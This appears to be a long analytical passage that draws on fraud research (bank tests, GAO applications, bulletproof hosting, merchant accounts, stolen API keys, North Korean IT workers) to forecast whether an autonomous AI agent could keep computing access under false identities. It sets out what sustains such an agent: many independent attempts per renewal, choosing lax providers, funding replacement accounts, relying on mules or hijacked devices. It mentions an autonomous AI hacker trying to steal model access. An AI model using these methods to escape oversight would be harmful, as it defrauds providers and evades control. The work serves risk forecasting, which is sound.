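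The later experiment tested whether banks treat risky customers differently. Under the "risk-based approach" that international rules prescribe, a bank should examine a customer more closely if there are signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real companies, some with a risky profile and some innocuous, and used them to ask for corporate accounts at all the world's internationally connected banks. An earlier version, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), describes the design in more detail. The researchers randomly assigned each of 12,000 banks and other financial firms to one of twelve companies, and they varied each company's home country, the wording of the request and the turnover it mentioned.

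The test randomly assigned which company contacted which bank, which removes a selection effect that would bias a study of real customers. Criminals with risky profiles may choose lenient banks, so banks could appear indifferent to risk simply because the strict ones never hear from risky customers.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on banks' responses |
|---|---|
| Signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion | Little or none; small differences for the strongest signs |
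| Turnover, from $500,000 to $30 million | No significant difference |

The company's risk made little difference to whether banks replied, offered an account or properly identified the company's owner. Scholars whom the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected banks to respond to risk. The experiment was big enough to reveal a large effect. With about 1,000 firms per company, if half of them replied, the margin of error on the difference in reply rates between any two companies would be about four percentage points.

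Findley and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that bank staff follow fixed routines, which they call organisational scripts. If the banks had weighed risk against reward, they should have been more wary of the suspicious companies or more eager to serve the $30 million ones, but they were neither. Ordinary psychological biases fit some of the results, but in some cases they would predict larger effects than those observed. If the scripts explanation is right, a forecaster doesn't need a separate reference class for each kind of customer, at least when predicting a bank's first response.

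The lack of a difference doesn't show that access is easy. A bank that demands certified documents from everyone is just as insensitive to risk as a bank that demands nothing. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, presented the experiment as evidence that banks disregard risk and accept risky customers. But equal offer rates could both be 5% or both be 80%, so whether banks accept many risky customers depends on how often they offered accounts and what they asked for first.

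### Where testers and criminals differ

Testers stop before doing harm, so they often measure only an early stage of fraud. In the bank experiment, the researchers recorded whether a bank was willing to offer an account. A bank that shows interest by email may still reject the customer once it sees the documents, or close the account when money starts to move. GAO tested a later stage, since its invented customers held real policies for months.

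Testers may be better or worse than criminals at getting approved. GAO's investigators behaved as ordinary consumers would and followed the instructions they received. When the broker stopped responding in the 2025 round, they gave up, whereas a fraudster could have called another broker. But GAO's staff were experienced, had time to deal with every request and faced no risk of arrest. I would guess that GAO's approval rates are too high for a careless fraudster and about right for a patient one, but I can't confirm this from the tests.

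A few applications also can't trigger a defence that depends on volume. The marketplaces had about 19.5 million customers in 2024, so GAO's 20 applications were roughly one per million. GAO reports that officials noticed brokers' accounts submitting more than 800 enrolments in a day, which may mean that several people were sharing one login. After the agency tightened its login rules in March 2024, the number of sessions fell sharply. An AI agent that made thousands of similar applications would face checks of this kind, so the success rate from 20 careful attempts would overstate how often it would succeed.

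Defences also change after a test. In August 2025 the government closed the special enrolment period that GAO's late-2024 applicants had used. Appleby (2026), in *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans, Trump Administration Has Added Some*, reports that in 2026 officials cancelled about 760,000 people's coverage in an anti-fraud effort and later restored some of it, but gave few details of how they chose whose coverage to cancel. GAO's last published check came before those cancellations, so its 18 invented customers might not have kept their coverage.

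The 760,000 cancellations aren't a count of frauds either, because officials may have wrongly removed some honest customers. Getting coverage back doesn't prove that a customer was honest, since the marketplace reinstated five invented customers in GAO's 2014 round. Officials could measure how well such a campaign works by planting new invented customers beforehand.

### Criminals' own books

Seized and leaked records avoid the problem of unrealistic testers because they come from businesses that served real offenders. In *Platforms in Everything*, Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) studied MaxiDed, a "bulletproof" hosting company. Bulletproof hosts rent servers to people who use them for crime, such as phishing sites, spam and networks of hijacked computers. Police shut MaxiDed down and seized the servers that ran its business. The researchers, two of whom worked for the Dutch police's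 high-tech crime unit, extracted the company's databases and compared them with outside sources. Theirs was the first empirical study of a major bulletproof host to use the host's own records.

Researchers can measure a recording probability directly by comparing the two kinds of source. Suppose a seized database shows that a host rented out 2,000 servers, and public blocklists reported 100 of them for abuse during the rental. Outsiders then saw 5% of the servers, but if only 500 were ever used for crime, they saw 20% of the abusive ones. The database shows who rented each server but not necessarily what they did with it, so researchers still have to estimate how many customers were criminals to work out the share of abuse that outsiders missed.

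The dates must match as well. Hosts reuse internet addresses, so an address may be on a blocklist because of what an earlier customer did. If researchers ignored the rental dates, they would count some of those old listings as detections and overstate how much outsiders knew.

*PharmaLeaks*, by McCoy and colleagues (2012), used leaked records from businesses that sold medicines online and paid outside advertisers, including spammers, a commission on each sale. Because the records list orders that customers actually placed, estimating income from them doesn't require assuming a loss on each stolen card, as Symantec did.

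Books can also separate income from profit. In an invented example, an online pharmacy takes in $10 million in a year. It spends $4 million on commissions, $2 million on medicines and their delivery, $1.5 million on processing card payments and $1 million on everything else, leaving a profit of $1.5 million. An outsider who estimated its sales perfectly but ignored its costs would put its profit at almost seven times the true figure. The difference matters for Qu and colleagues' self-sovereign agent, which would have to pay for its servers out of what remained after its other costs.

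A business's books are less useful for estimating success rates. MaxiDed's databases record its completed business and may omit people who tried to become customers and failed. A forecaster who counted only completed rentals would find a success rate of 100%, as would one who used the American identity theft survey after its questions about failed attempts were dropped. Records that included declined payments and rejected orders would be much better evidence, but only about attempts to deal with that one business.

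Those dealings usually aren't frauds against the business. A criminal doesn't need to deceive a host that tolerates crime, so a rental from MaxiDed is no evidence that an invented customer could get past the checks at an ordinary cloud provider. Such rentals do show that some people who need servers for crime can buy them openly instead of obtaining them by fraud. An agent could do the same, and the success rate of fraudulent applications would then understate its chances of finding a machine to run on.

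Seized businesses are also ones that got caught, and they may have been more careless than their competitors, or bigger and therefore more attractive to the police. If every host ran the same risk of seizure each year, those that stayed in business longest would be the most likely to end up in the data, so seized books could make criminal hosting look more durable than it usually is. If they were caught because they were careless, the books would make it look less durable. One complete set of books can't show which effect is larger, however many transactions it contains, because it covers only one business.

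## One payout or continuing access: how long fraud lasts

Most of the success rates discussed so far measure whether a fraud worked at a single moment. But a bank account that closes after a week could make a thief rich and still leave an agent unable to pay for next month's servers.

### Two definitions of success

A cash-out succeeds if the money leaves before the bank or other provider closes the account, and what happens afterward doesn't matter. Sustained access succeeds only if at least one account still works next month and the month after. A single account must therefore stay open for more than two months. An agent that replaced its closed accounts could eventually lose every account and still succeed, as long as at least one was working at each monthly check.

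METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026. An API key is a code that lets software use a company's AI models and charge the use to an account. Over three weeks, the attackers used about $600,000 worth of credits before staff traced the unusual use and cancelled the key. The theft succeeded if the credits count as the payout, but an attacker who needed the key for two months would have failed, because the key was cancelled before the first monthly check.

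The two success rates can differ greatly for the same accounts. In this invented example, fraudsters open 100 bank accounts under false names.

| | Money left before closure | No money left |
|---|---|---|
| Still open after two months | 5 | 10 |
| Closed within two months | 65 | 20 |

The cash-out rate is 70%, but only 15% of the accounts stay open for two months. A forecaster who used the cash-out rate as the chance of keeping an account that long would overestimate it by a factor of nearly five. The 10 accounts that stayed open without paying out are like GAO's invented insurance customers, who kept their coverage for months and never received any cash.

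Gaps between accounts also harm an agent more than a person. A human fraudster who loses an account can spend weeks finding another, but an agent whose only server shuts down stops running and can't look for another unless a copy survives elsewhere or somebody restarts it. Monthly checks could miss a week-long gap, so the right test for an agent with no spare copy is whether it has at least one working account at all times.

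### Fraud that ends with the payout

Fraud with a stolen card is usually a cash-out. The cardholder or the bank is likely to notice the fraud sooner or later, and the bank then cancels the card. A fraudster who takes over a bank account can also lose access, because the owner wants the account back. An agent could pay for a server with a stolen card, but it would need another card after each cancellation, and the provider might close the server account once the cardholder disputed the payment.

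Money mules let stolen money pass through their bank accounts, sometimes without realising it. Each account only has to stay open until the money has moved on. Bank accounts had a similar role in one North Korean scheme. The scheme earned more than $5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, published in April 2026. By the time the authorities seized 29 financial accounts, most of the money was gone, and the accounts held only tens of thousands of dollars, less than 2% of what the scheme had earned.

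A mule account could be useful to an agent for longer, since it belongs to a real person who can pass identity checks. But the agent would depend on that person, who could keep the money or close the account at any time.

A synthetic identity combines real and invented details into a person who doesn't exist. Typically, the fraudster borrows small amounts in that name and repays them for months so that lenders raise the credit limit. The fraudster then borrows as much as possible and stops paying. Lenders often book the loss as bad debt, so they don't record how long the fraud lasted.

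Suppose a fraudster uses an invented identity to open a credit card account with a £500 limit, pays every bill for 18 months, then spends up to a new limit of £10,000 and disappears. The fraud pays out only in month 18, but if success means keeping access to the account, it has been succeeding since month two and ends by the fraudster's choice. An AI agent that needed the account more than the £10,000 would have no reason to spend the money and disappear. The months of regular payments therefore closely resemble what such an agent would need, and its access could last longer than the fraudster's.

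Nobody can tell from confirmed cases how much longer, because invented customers who go on paying stay out of the data.

### Merchant accounts

A business needs a merchant account to take card payments, and an agent that sold services to the public might need one too. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied the merchant accounts of 40 programmes that sold counterfeit software or medicines through spam and similar advertising. They attempted 676 purchases over about two years and used the 429 that went through to identify which bank and account each programme was using at the time.

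Some brand owners made test purchases too, and complained to the card networks about the accounts that took the money. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. Without a complaint, accounts could last much longer, and one pharmacy programme used the same account at a Latvian bank for over a year.

Losing an account seldom ended a programme, as McCoy and colleagues' later purchases show.

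| After an account stopped working | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Programme took payment through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Programme took payment through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

The programme took payments again after about four-fifths of the losses, whether or not anyone had complained. With only 48 accounts in the right-hand column, the difference between 18% and 21% could easily be due to chance. But an agent would need a replacement after every closure, and even with an 80% chance each time, the chance of getting one every time falls quickly as closures add up.

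Complaints forced programmes to change banks, which could be expensive. Banks commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover disputed payments. A programme that had to leave its bank would probably forfeit this money, which in many cases could exceed $1 million. Finding another bank could also take weeks. A new agent would have less to forfeit, but might not have enough money to survive those weeks without sales.

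Persistent complaints worked better. One large software maker complained about all the programmes selling copies of its products and pursued each new account they opened. In 6 of the 16 cases where a software account drew complaints, no later purchase succeeded, compared with 4 of 32 for the pharmacies, where complaints were less thorough. The chance of renewal therefore depends on whether anyone keeps looking for new accounts after the first is closed.

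Some of the programmes that seemed to have stopped were probably still operating. A few may not have had time to reappear before the study ended, and others had learned to refuse orders from investigators. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* later described how rogue payment processors built systems to block test purchases but accept real customers' orders. Brand owners need a test purchase to identify an account, so the accounts best at refusing test purchases probably last longest and are the least likely to be in the data.

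The figures also cover more than fraud. Some banks seem to have known what these merchants were selling and charged higher fees for the risk. An agent that had to deceive its bank might have more trouble getting and keeping a merchant account.

### Free and stolen computing power

Continuous integration services automatically build and test software developers' code, and some are free. In *Robbery on DevOps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) found 1,974 cases of people using such services to mine cryptocurrency, and grouped the cases into 30 campaigns. The mining earned over $20,000 a month, and the longest job lasted 33 months.

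The 33 months is a maximum, so it is weak evidence of how long a typical job lasted. If providers had stopped a fifth of the remaining jobs every month, half would have ended in just over three months, but about one of the 1,974 would still have been running after 33 months. Li and colleagues found the cases from traces such as the miners' payment addresses, so they would have missed any miner who left no such traces.

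The campaigns used 607 accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub, an average of about 20 per campaign. Morin (2022), in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, describes another operation that regularly switched between accounts at several providers. An operation like this can last much longer than any of its accounts.

Like an agent, miners earn a little at a time and want their access to last. They can tolerate interruptions better than an agent can, because a miner who loses a machine loses only that machine's income until a replacement is running.

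A stolen API key gives an agent something it needs even more directly, the use of an AI model. The theft from METR lasted three weeks, partly because of circumstances that may be unusual. METR's staff were used to running very large tests and seeing spurious errors. The model's developer had provided the credits for free, so METR received no bill and the key had no spending limit. A paying customer might have noticed the theft within days.

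But the attackers were using about $200,000 worth of credits a week. An agent that used $200 worth might have gone unnoticed for much longer, so three weeks could be too long or too short an estimate for other cases. METR also describes a sustained attack in May 2026 by people who may have wanted access to advanced models. It found no evidence that they obtained anything that wasn't public.

### Workers hired under false names

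North Korea has thousands of IT workers who take remote jobs at Western companies under false identities, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). They want the salaries, which they send to North Korean agencies, according to *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) from IC3, the FBI's online crime centre. A worker therefore has to keep a job or keep finding new ones.

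American court cases give dates for some of these operations. The case with the 29 seized accounts involved accomplices in New Jersey and the stolen identities of more than 80 people. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* (May 2026) covers accomplices in New York and Nashville. InternetUA's *США викрили мережу фіктивних IT-працівників КНДР, які проникали в американські компанії* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, covers a fourth case, in which the department announced charges in October that prosecutors have yet to prove in court.

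| Case | Dates | Companies | Money earned | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | About 2021 to October 2024 | Over 100 | Over $5 million | About $50,000 |
| New York | June 2020 to August 2024 | Over 64 | Over $943,000 | About $15,000 |
| Nashville | July 2022 to August 2023 | At least 4 | Over $250,000 | About $62,000 |
| Ohio and Texas (alleged) | 2019 to July 2025 | Over 70 | About $3 million | About $43,000 |

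The operations lasted one to six years, but the individual jobs were probably much shorter. If a job paid $10,000 a month, the averages in the table would equal six weeks to six months of work. This estimate is rough because most of the totals are minimums and some jobs may have paid much less. Axios reports that in several cases managers realised something was wrong within weeks of hiring somebody, which would fit short jobs.

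The operations lasted because the workers replaced what they lost. The FBI has seen them go through bank accounts, addresses and social media accounts unusually fast, partly because providers keep banning them. The workers have also begun spreading their equipment across more homes, so a single police search now ends fewer jobs.

The end dates are mostly dates when the authorities stopped an accomplice. The Nashville accomplice's role ended in August 2023, when agents searched his home. The authorities also carried out searches in the New Jersey case in the month that scheme ended, but eight of the people charged were still at large in April 2026. The workers may have continued with other accomplices, so the dates could understate how long they kept finding jobs.

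These workers are the closest match to an agent that needs steady access. They use false identities, earn regular income and replace whatever they lose. An employer may also see no financial loss from a competent worker, at least until it learns who it hired. But the operations had a state's resources and relied on people in the United States who received company laptops at home and sometimes appeared on camera. An agent working alone would have neither, so it would probably do worse unless it could recruit people to help.

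| Kind of access | How long it lasts | What usually ends it | Resemblance to an agent's need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen card or account | Long enough for a payout | Owner or bank notices | Weak |
| Money-mule account | Long enough for the money to pass through | Bank, police or the mule | Weak, unless the mule keeps cooperating |
| Synthetic identity | Months of regular payments | Fraudster borrows up to the limit | Strong until the final borrowing |
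| Merchant account | Over a year in one case, usually under 30 days after a complaint | Bank closes the account | Strong, including the need for renewal |
| Free computing service | Up to 33 months | Provider stops the job | Fairly strong, though miners tolerate interruptions |
| Stolen AI key | Three weeks in one case | Owner notices the use | Right resource, but no renewal |
| Job under a false name | Probably months per job, years per operation | Employer notices or police act | Strong, but with human accomplices |

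### Why recorded durations mislead

Larger data sets on duration exist for other frauds. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly collects cases in which people defrauded their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. A third lasted six months or less, and 5% lasted more than five years.

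These fraudsters already had jobs and legitimate access, so 12 months is a poor base rate for an outsider opening accounts under a false name. The median duration also varied with the fraudster's position and how the fraud was discovered. It was 8 months for ordinary employees and 23 for owners and executives. It was 6 months when surveillance or monitoring exposed the fraud, and 24 when the police told the employer about it.

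If fraud is growing, a sample of frauds investigated in a given period contains too many short ones. Suppose half of all frauds last one year and half last five, and 20% more frauds start each year. Of the frauds that end now, the one-year frauds began a year ago and the five-year frauds began five years ago, when about half as many frauds were starting. About two-thirds of the frauds that end now will therefore be short. ACFE's median duration fell from 18 months in 2016 to 12 in 2022 and has stayed there. Employers may have become faster at detecting fraud, but a change in the mix of cases could also have lowered the median.

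The bias is worse in a study limited to frauds that began recently. In the same example, if researchers looked only at frauds that began in the past three years, every case they found would have lasted one year, because the five-year frauds would still be going on unnoticed.

A snapshot of live accounts has the opposite bias, which is why a random audit should include closed accounts too. Suppose fraudsters open 100 false accounts a month at a provider, and 90 of these last one month while 10 last a year. The average account lasts 2.1 months. On a typical day, 90 of the short-lived accounts and 120 of the long-lived ones are open, so more than half of the accounts in a snapshot are long-lived, compared with a tenth of those opened. The accounts in the snapshot will last an average of

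(90 × 1 + 120 × 12) / 210 = 7.3 months

from opening to closure, more than three times the true average. The researchers wouldn't yet know when the open accounts would close. If they recorded each account's age on the day of the snapshot instead, they would get an average of about 3.6 months, which is still too high.

Frauds that nobody finds have no recorded duration. Suppose employers eventually find 60% of the frauds that their staff commit. Half of all frauds would then equal 83% of the ones they find. In ACFE's data, finding that share takes between two and three years, so that would be the median time to detection for all frauds, instead of 12 months. If employers found fewer than half of all frauds, there would be no median, because most frauds would never be detected.

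Researchers can easily overlook frauds that take years to come to light. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses records of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2003 to 2020 to compare the year of each violation with the year regulators announced it. Regulators announced only about 30% of the frauds in the year they happened. On the main market, half took at least two years to be announced, and one took 16.

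Just 2.2% of the frauds were still undetected after eight years. Wang and colleagues therefore assumed that a company's record was clean if regulators hadn't flagged it for at least eight years. They needed reliably honest cases to test a fraud-detection model, and an older record is indeed safer than a recent one. But the 2.2% is a share of the frauds that regulators eventually detected, so it can't show how many they never will. If q is the share of all frauds that regulators ever detect,

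share still undetected after eight years = (1 − q) + 0.022 × q

| Share of frauds ever detected (q) | Still undetected after eight years |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 50% | 51% |
| One-third | 67% |

The observed delays would be the same in every row, so they provide no evidence about which row is right. Wang and colleagues note that regulators prefer to be sure before they declare a fraud, even if some frauds go undetected as a result. The main market had 687 unflagged company records for every 100 flagged ones. If regulators only ever detect half of all frauds, about 100 more are hidden among the 687, so about 15% of the unflagged records are fraudulent.

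The 2.2% is probably too low even as a share of the frauds that regulators will eventually detect, because a study published in 2025 can't include an eight-year delay for a fraud committed in 2019. The delays also don't measure continuing access. A one-day violation discovered nine years later has a nine-year delay, although the offender may have gained nothing after the first day.

A provider could avoid most of these problems by following accounts that it knew to be false from the start, such as ones its own testers had opened. Suppose testers open 100 accounts and the provider's ordinary checks close 20 of them in the first month. Of the remaining 80, 30 are only a month old when the test ends. The other 50 go through a second month, and the checks close 10 of them. The chance of lasting two months is then

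80/100 × 40/50 = 64%

Statisticians call this a Kaplan–Meier estimate. It counts the 30 newer accounts for the one month testers observed them. Leaving those accounts out would give 57%, and assuming they all lasted two months would give 70%.

Researchers can treat a fraudster who stops by choice in the same way. The invented borrower who disappeared after 18 months would count as having kept the account for at least 18 months. This works only if the decision to stop is unrelated to the risk of closure. If fraudsters tend to disappear just as the lender becomes suspicious, the estimate will overstate how long access lasts.

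## Calculating continuing access from single-attempt success rates

Few researchers have followed false accounts from opening to closure. Forecasters more often have a success rate per attempt, such as the 30% in the earlier invented example of false applications. The chance of keeping access for a year depends on that rate, but also on how often access must be renewed, how many attempts the fraudster makes each time, and whether those attempts tend to fail together.

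Suppose an agent must renew its access every month and loses it permanently if it misses one renewal. If it makes one attempt each month, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.30, its chance of keeping access for a year is 0.30¹², or about one in two million.

If the agent can make several independent attempts at each renewal, it misses the renewal only if they all fail. With p for the success rate per attempt, k for the number of attempts per renewal and n for the number of renewals,

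chance of unbroken access = (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ

With ten attempts per renewal, each renewal succeeds 97% of the time and the chance of an unbroken year is 71%. With twenty attempts, the chance of an unbroken year rises to 99%. Going from one attempt to ten raises a fraudster's chance of getting a single payout from 30% to 97%, about threefold, but it raises the agent's chance of completing all twelve renewals more than a millionfold.

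### When attempts fail together

Extra attempts help this much only if they can fail for different reasons. If a provider starts requiring a video call and the agent can't pass one, all ten applications will fail.

In the table below, a single attempt succeeds 30% of the time in every column. In the middle column, the controls block every attempt in a random 5% of months, and attempts in the other months are independent. In the right-hand column, all the attempts in a month succeed or fail together.

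| Attempts per renewal | Independent | All blocked in 5% of months | One shared fate each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million |
| 5 | 11% | 8% | 1 in 2 million |
| 10 | 71% | 41% | 1 in 2 million |
| 20 | 99% | 54% | 1 in 2 million |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 54% | 1 in 2 million |

The middle column never rises above 54%, because that is the chance of going twelve months without a block (0.95¹²).

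Dependence between months has the opposite effect. If an agent uses one forged document for the whole year, and the provider's check either always accepts it or always rejects it, the chance of keeping access all year is 30% even with one attempt per renewal.

AI agents' repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of METR's tests, in which models attempted the same tasks several times. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Some tasks may be harder than they look, in which case an agent could do better by switching to another provider. Zhao also points out that runs launched together can share infrastructure or produce nearly identical outputs, and switching provider might not help with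 that.

An attack on the AI company Perplexity shows that persistence can fail. *Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, reports that an autonomous AI hacker spent two weeks trying and failing to steal access to AI models that Perplexity paid for. Even at a 5% success rate per attempt, 100 independent attempts would have given the hacker a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. But the report doesn't give the number of attempts, so it can't show whether they were independent.

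Testers could measure the dependence between applications by sending them in pairs. When each application has a 30% chance of success, both will succeed in 9% of pairs if their outcomes are independent and in 30% if they always succeed or fail together. Zhao uses the same quantity, the chance that two runs both succeed, to learn about AI agents' failures.

Success rates for pairs of applications still wouldn't determine the chance of keeping access for a year. Suppose both applications succeed in 15% of pairs. The controls might block every attempt in 40% of months and let half through in the rest, or they might let every attempt through in 11% of months and about 21% through in the rest. With ten attempts per renewal, the chance of an unbroken year of access is about 0.2% in the first case and 37% in the second. Testers would have to send larger batches of applications to tell the two cases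 apart.

### How often accounts close

An agent whose accounts last longer than a month needs fewer than twelve renewals. The simplest assumption is a constant closure rate, under which an open account has the same chance of closing every month. If that chance is 20%, only 7% of accounts last a year, but the agent needs a replacement only in the months when its account closes. With c for the monthly closure rate and f for the chance that every attempt at a replacement fails,

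chance of an unbroken year = (1 − c × f)¹²

With one attempt per replacement, f is 0.7 and the chance of continuing access is 16%, instead of one in two million. With ten independent attempts per replacement, the chance is 93%.

If the closure rate is constant, an account that has been open for a year is no safer than a new one. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed the same model for AI agents' failures on long tasks. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through one day's work has a 25% chance of getting through two days' work. According to Zhao, Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

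The assumption of a constant rate also fails for accounts if providers watch new ones most closely. Suppose a provider closes 40% of false accounts in their first month and 5% of the remaining ones in each later month. About 34% will last a year. A forecaster who assumed a constant rate would expect 0.2% to last that long if they used the first-month figure, and 54% if they used the later one. An agent that replaces a closed account also faces the 40% first-month rate again.

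The closure rate can fall over time even if no account becomes safer with age. Suppose half of all accounts are with a strict provider that closes 50% of its accounts each month, and half with a lax one that closes 5%. The combined closure rate falls from 27.5% in the first month to about 7% in the sixth, because most of the strict provider's accounts have already been closed. Ord notes that mixing easier and harder tasks could have the same effect on AI agents' results.

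An agent that knew which provider was lax could open its next account there and face a 5% risk from the start. If accounts instead became safer with age, no choice of provider would make a new account that safe.

Zhao proved that an agent's success curve, when based on one run per task, often can't show whether the failure rate within a task falls, stays constant or rises. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these possibilities under certain assumptions. In one release of METR's data, repeated runs gave evidence against a constant or falling rate for five advanced models, but in another release the result depended on how METR obtained the human completion times. The equivalent for fraud would be to open several accounts in the same way at the same provider and follow each until it closes.

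### When accounts pay for their replacements

The calculations so far assume that the agent keeps one account at a time. An agent that earned money through one account could use the money to open several more, each of which could fund others. Mathematicians call this a branching process. Francis Galton and Henry Watson studied one in the 1870s to learn how often surnames die out.

Let m be the average number of replacements that an account yields before it closes, and q the probability that the line of accounts descended from it eventually dies out. If an account has two replacements, the line dies out only if both of their lines do, which has probability q² if they are independent. Averaging over every possible number of replacements gives

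q = P(0) + P(1) × q + P(2) × q² + …

where P(k) is the probability of exactly k replacements. *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* uses the same equation for disease outbreaks, with infected people in place of accounts.

If the number of replacements follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that occur at a steady average rate, the equation becomes

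q = e^(−m(1 − q))

For m = 1.5, both 0.417 and 1 solve the equation. The probability that the line eventually dies out is the smaller solution, as the first few generations show. The first account has no replacements with probability 0.22. The chance that the line has died out is 0.31 by the second generation and 0.36 by the third, and it keeps rising towards 0.417 without ever passing it.

When m is 1 or less, the only solution between 0 and 1 is 1, so the line is certain to die out unless every account yields exactly one replacement. If the number varies around an average of one, some accounts yield more than one replacement and others none, and eventually every remaining account yields none.

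When m is below one, an agent is certain to lose all its accounts eventually, but this can take more than a year. Suppose each account lasts one month and yields a Poisson number of replacements with mean m = 0.9. A line starting from one account has a 6% chance of surviving twelve rounds of replacement. If the agent starts with 20 independent accounts, the chance that at least one line survives is about 73%. A forecaster therefore can't predict whether the agent will still have access after a year just by checking whether m is above one.

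The average also doesn't show how unevenly accounts produce replacements. Every row of the next table has m = 1.5, and the agent starts with one, five or ten independent accounts. Starting with n accounts changes the chance of extinction from q to qⁿ, because all n lines must die out.

| How replacements vary | One account | Five accounts | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five attempts per account, each with a 30% chance | 32% | 0.3% | 0.001% |
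| Poisson | 42% | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| Constant closure rate | 67% | 13% | 1.7% |
| Very uneven, with no replacement for 76% of accounts | 93% | 70% | 50% |

If accounts close at a constant rate, extinction is more likely than in the Poisson row, because many accounts close early and a few last long enough to yield many replacements. *Exploration of Superspreading Events in 2015 MERS-CoV Outbreak in Korea* derives the corresponding distribution for patients who recover at a constant rate. Applied to accounts, that distribution gives an extinction probability of 1/m when m is above one.

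The bottom row uses the formula from *Trade-off between local transmission and long-range dispersal drives infectious disease outbreak size*, with a dispersion parameter of 0.1. In this row, most accounts yield nothing, so a line usually ends before it reaches one of the few that do. In *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data*, simulated epidemics with similarly uneven transmission also often died out early.

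### When conditions change for every account

Starting with more accounts helps much less if one change in the controls affects them all. Suppose m is equally likely to be 3 or 0.3 each month. Over a long period, the number of accounts tends to shrink even though m averages 1.65, because one month of each kind multiplies the expected number by 3 × 0.3, or 0.9.

In such cases, survival depends on the average of log m, not the average of m. *Criticality for branching processes in random environment* sets out the general theory, and *Catastrophe-dispersion models in random and varying environments across generations* (2026) applies it to colonies of organisms that suffer catastrophes. If the average of log m is zero or less, extinction is certain except in trivial cases, though starting with a thousand accounts would delay it.

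A line can also end without warning. *Sudden extinction of a critical branching process in random environment* (2008) proves that in some borderline cases, where the average of log m is neither clearly positive nor clearly negative, a population can be enormous one generation before a single very unfavourable environment wipes it out. A new identity rule that closed thousands of accounts at once would be the equivalent for an agent, so having many open accounts is weak evidence that access will last.

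### What replacements cost

The number of replacements also depends on how much money an account brings in. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs, which include running the model, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees, and failed attempts. A fraud that is profitable for a person may not bring in enough to cover an agent's costs.

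Suppose each attempt to open an account costs £20 and succeeds 30% of the time, and a successful account brings in £100 before it closes. A fraudster with no other costs makes an average of £10 per attempt. An agent that must also spend £40 on servers during the account's life has £60 left, enough for three more attempts. With R for the income from an account, C for the running costs over its life and a for the cost of an attempt,

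m = p × (R − C) / a

which here is 0.30 × 60 / 20, or 0.9. The fraudster makes a profit, while the agent's line of accounts is certain to die out. If attempts cost £12 each, the agent could afford five, and m would be 1.5.

An agent that exactly broke even would have an m of 1, so in this model its line would still die out. It would need a surplus, or savings to get through a run of failures. With £60 and attempts costing £20 each, it would get no replacement 34% of the time. With £200 it could make ten attempts, and if they were independent, all ten would fail only 3% of the time.

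There is little evidence on how large a real agent's surplus would be. Qu and colleagues describe one agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. They also cite a model that costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 for a full week. An agent with that income and cost would have about $32 a week left for servers, fees and new accounts. But the two figures come from different systems, and Qu and colleagues note a lack of comprehensive benchmarks that measure revenue and cost together.

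An agent running on hijacked household devices would avoid most of these costs, since it wouldn't need to rent anything or pass an identity check. The branching equation would still apply, with m as the number of devices each hijacked device takes over before somebody disconnects or repairs it. Success rates for false applications would not affect this m. Zhou and Freeman expect such a system to be slow, with a doubling time of days, but hard to shut down because it has no central point.

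### Which inputs fraud data supply

Fraud data supply some estimates of p and a few lifetimes, with the biases already described, but they almost never show how many attempts a fraudster made at each renewal. In McCoy and colleagues' study of merchant accounts, programmes resumed taking payments after about four-fifths of their losses. This success rate per renewal could reflect one attempt with an 80% chance of success, or four to five independent attempts with a 30% chance each. Researchers who counted the GitHub accounts behind cryptocurrency mining knew how many accounts each campaign had, but not how many applications had failed.

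Dependence between attempts is even harder to find in published figures, because a yearly total doesn't show whether the failures were spread evenly or all came in the week after a rule change. A provider could look for such clusters in its own logs if it could tell which applications came from the same fraudster.

These gaps can matter more than errors in p. If an agent makes ten independent attempts at each of twelve renewals, its chance of a year of unbroken access is 26% when p is 20%, 71% when p is 30%, and 93% when p is 40%. With p fixed at 30%, the chance rises from one in two million if the agent makes one independent attempt per renewal to 99% if it makes twenty.

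## Using fraud data to forecast an AI agent's success

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that an AI agent could keep access to a cloud provider for a year under invented names. The forecaster has only the 8.7% success rate from the provider's logs in the earlier example, and doesn't know that the true rate is 30%.

### From the raw figure to a forecast

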